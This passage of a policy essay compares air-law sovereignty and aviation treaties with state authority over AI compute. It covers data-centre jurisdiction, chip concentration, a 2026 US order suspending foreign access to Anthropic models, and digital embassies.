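Krishnamurthy wants states to have less authority over the internet. He acknowledges that, on the prevailing view, current law gives states territorial sovereignty online, but he wants the law to change because it does not stop governments from splitting the internet into national networks. His model is the law of the sea, under which a coastal state's rights weaken with distance from the shore and other countries keep the right to use the water for certain peaceful purposes. States would likewise hold layers of limited rights on the internet, subject to the digital rights of others.

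That proposal is closer to Westlake's right of innocent passage than to the Chicago Convention. It would be hard to apply in practice, because maritime zones begin at a baseline along the coast, and a service with users, servers and owners in three different countries has no obvious equivalent. The old objection to copying coastal rules was that coastal waters are not essential to a state. It also applies here, since few governments could do without the networks that run their banks and power grids.

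### Common safety rules among sovereign states

In *Past as Prologue*, written around 2000, Cuéllar focused less on who controls the air than on how states made flying safer. He proposed the aviation security treaties as a model for cooperation against cybercrime and cyberterrorism. The Tokyo Convention of 1963 required states to return a hijacked aircraft to its commander but did not oblige them to punish the hijackers. The Hague Convention of 1970 obliged them to prosecute or extradite hijackers, and the Montreal Convention of 1971 extended that duty to sabotage and attacks on navigation facilities. In Cuéllar's view, each narrow agreement made the network safer and more valuable, which encouraged states to accept the next one.

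ICAO could not punish a country that broke the rules, but states with large aviation markets could deny that country access to them. In 1982 the G7 countries withdrew landing rights from Afghanistan because it had neither prosecuted nor extradited the hijackers of a Pakistani airliner. The threat of the same penalty helped persuade South Africa to prosecute hijackers who had attempted a coup in the Seychelles. Airspace sovereignty supports this method because a state that may exclude foreign aircraft can make their entry conditional on good conduct.

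Cuéllar recognised that the two fields differ. Aircraft visibly enter a country's territory, whereas information can cross borders without obviously affecting physical sovereignty. Plane crashes also frighten the public in a way that computer crime usually does not. He therefore proposed starting modestly, by amending the Montreal Convention to cover cyberattacks that endanger aviation, including attacks on the power grids that airports need.

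The analogy is weaker for attacks by governments. Most states had good reason to want hijackers punished, even if some sympathised with particular groups. Many of the states that would have to enforce rules against cyber intrusion carry out intrusions themselves, and Corn and Taylor were defending states' freedom to do so.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, applies the aviation model to AI. It proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, rather than individual companies or AI projects, based on whether they oversee their AI developers adequately. Participating states would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export AI inputs to those jurisdictions, including the specialised chips that provide compute.

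A country with weak AI oversight would thus lose access to foreign markets, much as a country with unsafe airlines may lose landing rights. The system would work only if the largest economies took part and customs officials could tell where AI had contributed to a product. The second condition is hard to meet because officials can see an airliner's nationality painted on it but can't tell by looking at a machine part which AI system helped design it.

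Trager and colleagues also borrow from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. Cuéllar had doubted it was a good model. The task force's recommendations were broad and not legally binding, and nobody could measure money laundering directly, so evaluators had to visit each country to see how its policies worked in practice. Inspectors of national AI oversight would probably face similar problems.

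In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, an AI governance paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, Stauffacher (2026) calls civil aviation the analogy "most often reached for" but prefers bank regulation after 2008. After the crisis, governments agreed on shared standards, including extra capital and wind-up plans, for banks whose failure would endanger the global system. They did not try to harmonise all of finance. Regulators identify these banks by combining size with judgements about how complex, interconnected and replaceable they are.

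Stauffacher wants to treat AI in the same way. Binding international rules would cover only loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. These rules would apply to exceptionally capable models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk at a lower threshold, 10²⁵. States would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters such as testing methods and would decide everything else for themselves. Compute thus helps determine which models are regulated. Stauffacher also discusses control over compute as "infrastructure sovereignty", which he considers largely compatible with international cooperation. He thinks national races to build frontier models and conflicting regulations are more likely to cause fragmentation.

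Banking is a better guide than aviation to which AI systems the rules should cover, because aviation standards apply to ordinary airliners as well as exceptional ones. But aviation is more useful for working out how to make the rules binding, since ICAO is based on a treaty and the Basel Committee, which sets banking standards, has no legal power over states.

Stauffacher also argues that most countries will reject binding rules on extreme risks unless the same agreement gives them access to AI. Aviation is a partial counterexample, because governments accepted common technical rules in 1944 without a general exchange of traffic rights. They did so because each expected its own citizens and airlines to fly. A country with no prospect of building or using advanced AI would have less to gain from rules that restrict the technology.

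## Where the comparison with compute holds and where it fails

### Title to the land and to the service

A data centre, unlike the air in 1901, stands within a state's recognised territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) explains that governments usually claim authority over data centres on the territorial principle, which covers conduct that occurs inside a state's borders or has substantial effects there. The host state can therefore license, inspect, tax or close the building.

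Governments dispute authority over services and data that cross borders. A user in one country may send a request to servers in a second, run by a company from a third, and all three governments can claim authority over some part of the transaction. The Paris Convention settled whose claim to airspace comes first, but no general treaty does this for cloud services. Krishnamurthy's proposal for layered rights online would be one way to settle these competing claims.

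The comparison with airspace works better for data crossing a border than for the buildings that house the computers. Data enters a country from outside, as a balloon did, and in 1906 the Institute of International Law already accepted that states could block radio waves above their territory. A government can likewise block a foreign online service, but that only keeps the service out. To allow the service in on its own terms, the government has to regulate machines abroad. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins note in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that such laws are hard to enforce and that other states may contest them.

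### Location, operator and chips

Richardson and colleagues measured how often a data centre's operator comes from a different country than the site. They searched 193 countries, excluding the United States, until the third quarter of 2024. For each one, they asked the AI search engine Perplexity whether the country had "any sovereign compute projects", then checked the sources by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a recorded value of $360 billion. Few owners publish how many chips they have, so the researchers used investment as a rough measure of compute. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided its cloud services.

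| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, including those in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Where the operator was known, US companies accounted for about three-quarters of the investment. Every AI project with available chip information used US-designed chips. A site can therefore be on a country's own territory but have a foreign operator and a foreign chip supplier.

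Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government could claim jurisdiction over about 76% of the world's compute. They start from an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and add 48% of the remaining 46%. The result is very rough because the 54% comes from a survey of the largest cloud companies' data centres, while the 48% comes from a mixed sample that includes projects not yet built. Their search question also asked about partnerships with large companies, which may have favoured projects with foreign partners. The finding that US companies run much of the compute outside the United States is more reliable than the exact percentage.

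US law reaches these sites through the nationality principle, which lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies abroad. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid legal order can require a US provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. China also has laws that require its companies to give the government data held abroad. Franzese tied sovereignty to a state's ability to guard its borders, but here a government acts through a company's head office on its own soil. Jurisdiction does not guarantee control, however. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that control depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements with the host country.

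In aviation, the partial counterpart to a cloud provider's home government is the state of registry, the country where an aircraft is registered. Under the Tokyo Convention of 1963, that state has jurisdiction over offences on board even when the aircraft is abroad. But the Chicago Convention requires it to make its aircraft follow the flight rules of whatever country they are in, so the two countries mostly avoid conflicting demands. A cloud provider has no such assurance, because its home government may order it to disclose data that the host country forbids it to disclose.

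The parallel with registration is an inference from the two bodies of law, since Richardson and colleagues do not discuss aircraft. It also fails because a data centre, unlike an aircraft, may have more than one nationality. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and G42, an AI group aligned with the government of the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates keep ownership of the physical infrastructure through G42, while Microsoft has operational control and must meet security obligations under an agreement between governments.

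### Unequal endowments

Every state acquired airspace along with its territory, whereas compute has to be built or bought. Some airspace was worth far more than the rest, as Siberia's was to European airlines, but even a poor country had airspace that foreign airlines might want to use.

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues checked which AI chips six large US and Chinese cloud companies offered in each of their 187 regions, which are clusters of data centres that customers can choose between. Only 39 countries had a region, and 30 had one with AI chips. China and the United States together had 49 of the 101 regions with AI chips. The newest chip in the survey, Nvidia's H100, was available in eight US regions and one in the Netherlands.

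A survey of public cloud AI compute classed countries with newer chips, suited to training AI models, as the "Compute North". Countries in the "Compute South" had older chips, more useful for running models that someone else had trained. "Compute Deserts" had no public cloud AI compute. The survey left out companies' private clusters and could not count the chips in each region.

More recent figures show a similar concentration. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the US share of high-performance AI compute at about 75% in 2025 and the European Union's at under 5%. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no publicly known major AI chip cluster in operation. Google alone held roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

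Countries can change their position, though. The Emirates had three cloud regions in the 2023 survey, and none offered the AI chips the survey covered. When Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the returns on a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries, the Emirates came first, mainly because projects there take about 22 months, compared with 42 in Germany. A year's delay to a US site would cost more than a doubling of its electricity price. The ranking leaves out the recent war between the United States and Iran, and the Emirates fall to sixth in a long-conflict scenario. A government can still bargain with land, power and quick permits, much as it can with a useful air route.

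Tanner and colleagues conclude that full self-sufficiency is infeasible for almost any country, because AI depends on a chain of inputs with choke points in different places. China refines most of the world's supply of several critical minerals, the United States leads in chip design, and Taiwan makes the most advanced chips. They propose "managed interdependence" instead, in which a government maps its dependencies, spreads them among suppliers and makes it easier to switch. Their publisher, the Brookings Institution, takes donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell the services that a self-sufficient country would stop buying. But the World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), produced with the consultancy Bain, also provides evidence of concentration. It reports that one Taiwanese company makes more than 90% of advanced AI chips, and that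 the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns.

Several countries, including some with little compute of their own, can therefore withhold something that others need. A country without a key input, spare electricity or a large market has much less to offer, and sovereignty over its territory does not make up for that.

### What governments can see

A large data centre is even harder to hide than a modern aircraft, because it stays in one place, holds hundreds or thousands of AI chips and draws megawatts of power. Lehdonvirta and colleagues give this as a reason to govern AI through compute, which officials can observe and measure more easily than data or algorithms.

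The chips inside a data centre are harder to observe than the building. Cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential. Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed ten experts, three of whom worked for such companies, and none gave them a figure. One interviewee thought that any smuggled chips in China were probably in private clusters, where they would attract less attention.

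Remote use is harder still to observe, because a developer can rent compute in another country without moving any equipment. Even the provider may not know its users' nationalities. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop foreigners from using two of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company cut off access for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

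Providers know which accounts use their machines and how much. Richardson and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, suggest that operators could keep records for governments and verify what AI companies report about their compute. This would be a fair substitute for radar, but the records would belong to a private company, often one that answers to another government. That weakens enforcement more than legal title. As with the air, a state could claim authority over remote compute before being able to police it, but it would have to rely on someone else to report violations.

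### Closing a sky and cutting off a supply

States closed their skies to keep foreigners out, whereas a country that relies on foreign compute often worries that the supplier will stop serving it. According to Lawfare, a legal and security publication, the US government can make US providers cut off service to any country that relies on them, and it can access the data those providers hold.

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China from 2022. Nvidia designed two versions of its chips to stay within the limits, and the government soon extended the controls to those too. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues found no Chinese cloud region offering the H100. In May 2025, however, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a broader Biden-era rule on AI exports.

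The order of 12 June 2026 applied to AI models. Earlier US controls had mainly targeted chips and hardware, according to Martin's DW report *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic disputed the grounds but complied the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order by letter. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

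The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as its most likely legal basis. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. Officials had regularly sent such letters about chip exports to China, but never one this broad.

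European politicians took the episode as proof of dependence. The French MP Philippe Latombe called it a clear case of a "kill switch", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. IAPP's own article treats the episode as a security problem that needs better governance. The French AI and Digital Council considers the threat real but thinks a long or large-scale cut-off of ordinary cloud and office services is unlikely. It also notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in October 2019 after a US executive order.

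The June order is weak evidence that the US government meant to coerce its allies, because it followed a report of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, covered all foreigners, and lasted 18 days. Whatever the motive, users abroad lost access to the models, which is good evidence that the government can cut them off.

An airline that needs the Siberian route depends on a state that air law allows to withhold it. A country whose foreign ministry relies on a US model depends on the US government in a similar way, though this comparison is an inference from the history. Airlines could sometimes fly round a closed country, and some users can switch to a model whose weights they are free to download. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes Chinese models of this kind as rivals to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model than Fable 5. The comparison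 fails on territory, because a state that closes its sky acts within its own borders, whereas the June order cut off people in their own countries.

### A ministry in state B

Suppose a ministry in state B uses a US company's model to process benefit claims. The model runs on US-designed chips in a data centre in B, and a US cloud company operates the site. The table shows how the powers described above apply to this case.

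| Layer | Who can stop the service | What territorial sovereignty gives B |
|---|---|---|
| Site and electricity | B's government or the local grid company | Full power to license, inspect, close or seize the site |
| Operation | The cloud company, by choice or under a US order | Authority over local staff and equipment, and the power to require a local operator |
| Chips | The US government, or another country in the supply chain, by blocking replacements | Control of the chips already in B, but no right to new ones |
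| Model | The US developer, by choice or under a US order | Authority over a local branch, but not over the head office |

Withdrawing a model can take effect within hours, as it did in June. A ban on new chips takes years to do the same damage, because installed chips keep working and operators replace chips and servers every three to six years.

An order like the one in June would cut off the ministry even though the data centre is in B, because the June order applied to users by nationality. Switching to another cloud company might not help either, since Anthropic still had to restore Fable 5 on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft when the controls ended.

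The US government could also demand the ministry's data from the cloud company without interrupting the service. B could make disclosure a crime, but the company would then have to break either B's law or US law. Encryption helps if only the ministry holds the keys, but the claims have to be decrypted for the model to process them.

B's power to seize the site is therefore less useful than it looks, because B could take the building and the chips and still have no model it could lawfully or practically run. If the ministry has downloaded a model's weights, has local staff who can run it, and keeps spare chips, a foreign supplier could deny it improvements but could not easily switch the model off. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) makes a similar distinction between legal sovereignty, meaning jurisdiction and formal ownership, and operational sovereignty, meaning the ability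 to run the system. B has legal sovereignty over everything on its soil, but it has operational sovereignty only when everything the service needs is there too.

### Arrangements that carry over

Some of aviation's methods still suit compute, including granting access by agreement, as countries do in bilateral air agreements. A country with land and electricity could admit a foreign operator in return for guaranteed capacity, notice before any cut-off and a procedure for handling conflicting demands over data. Richardson and colleagues expect that the United States would have to negotiate with host countries if it regulated data centres through their operators. The arrangement between Microsoft and G42 already combines a commercial contract with commitments between governments.

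Registration could support such agreements. A public register might list each large site's owner, operator and chips, and so show which governments have a claim over it. This extrapolates from aviation, but a register is clearly needed, because Richardson and colleagues could not identify an operator for 36% of the investment they recorded. It would not show who uses the chips remotely.

Conditional access has already begun. On 26 June, four days before lifting the controls, the US government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The same week, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios. An airline seeking landing rights can read the standards it has to meet, but the government had not published its reasons for the June order, so a foreign ministry could not have known how to qualify for access.

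Digital embassies are closer to an exchange between sovereigns. A country keeps data or runs computing abroad under its own law, with the host's consent. Estonia, which suffered large cyberattacks in 2007, signed the first such agreement, with Luxembourg, in 2017 so that it could restore government services if its own systems failed. Monaco made a similar agreement with Luxembourg in 2021. Bahrain instead passed a general law that allows foreign law to apply in designated cloud facilities, and Saudi Arabia has drafted a law with three types of hub, from sites wholly under a guest country's law to shared ones.

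As with the freedoms of the air, the host can grant this exemption only because it is sovereign over the site. The World Economic Forum warns that the arrangement also depends on lasting political trust, clear rules on who may see the data, and protection against the host reclaiming capacity when its own demand rises. It advises against relying on a single provider. A treaty with the host does not bind the supplier's government, so if a US company ran the embassy's servers or provided its model, the US government could still order the company to stop.
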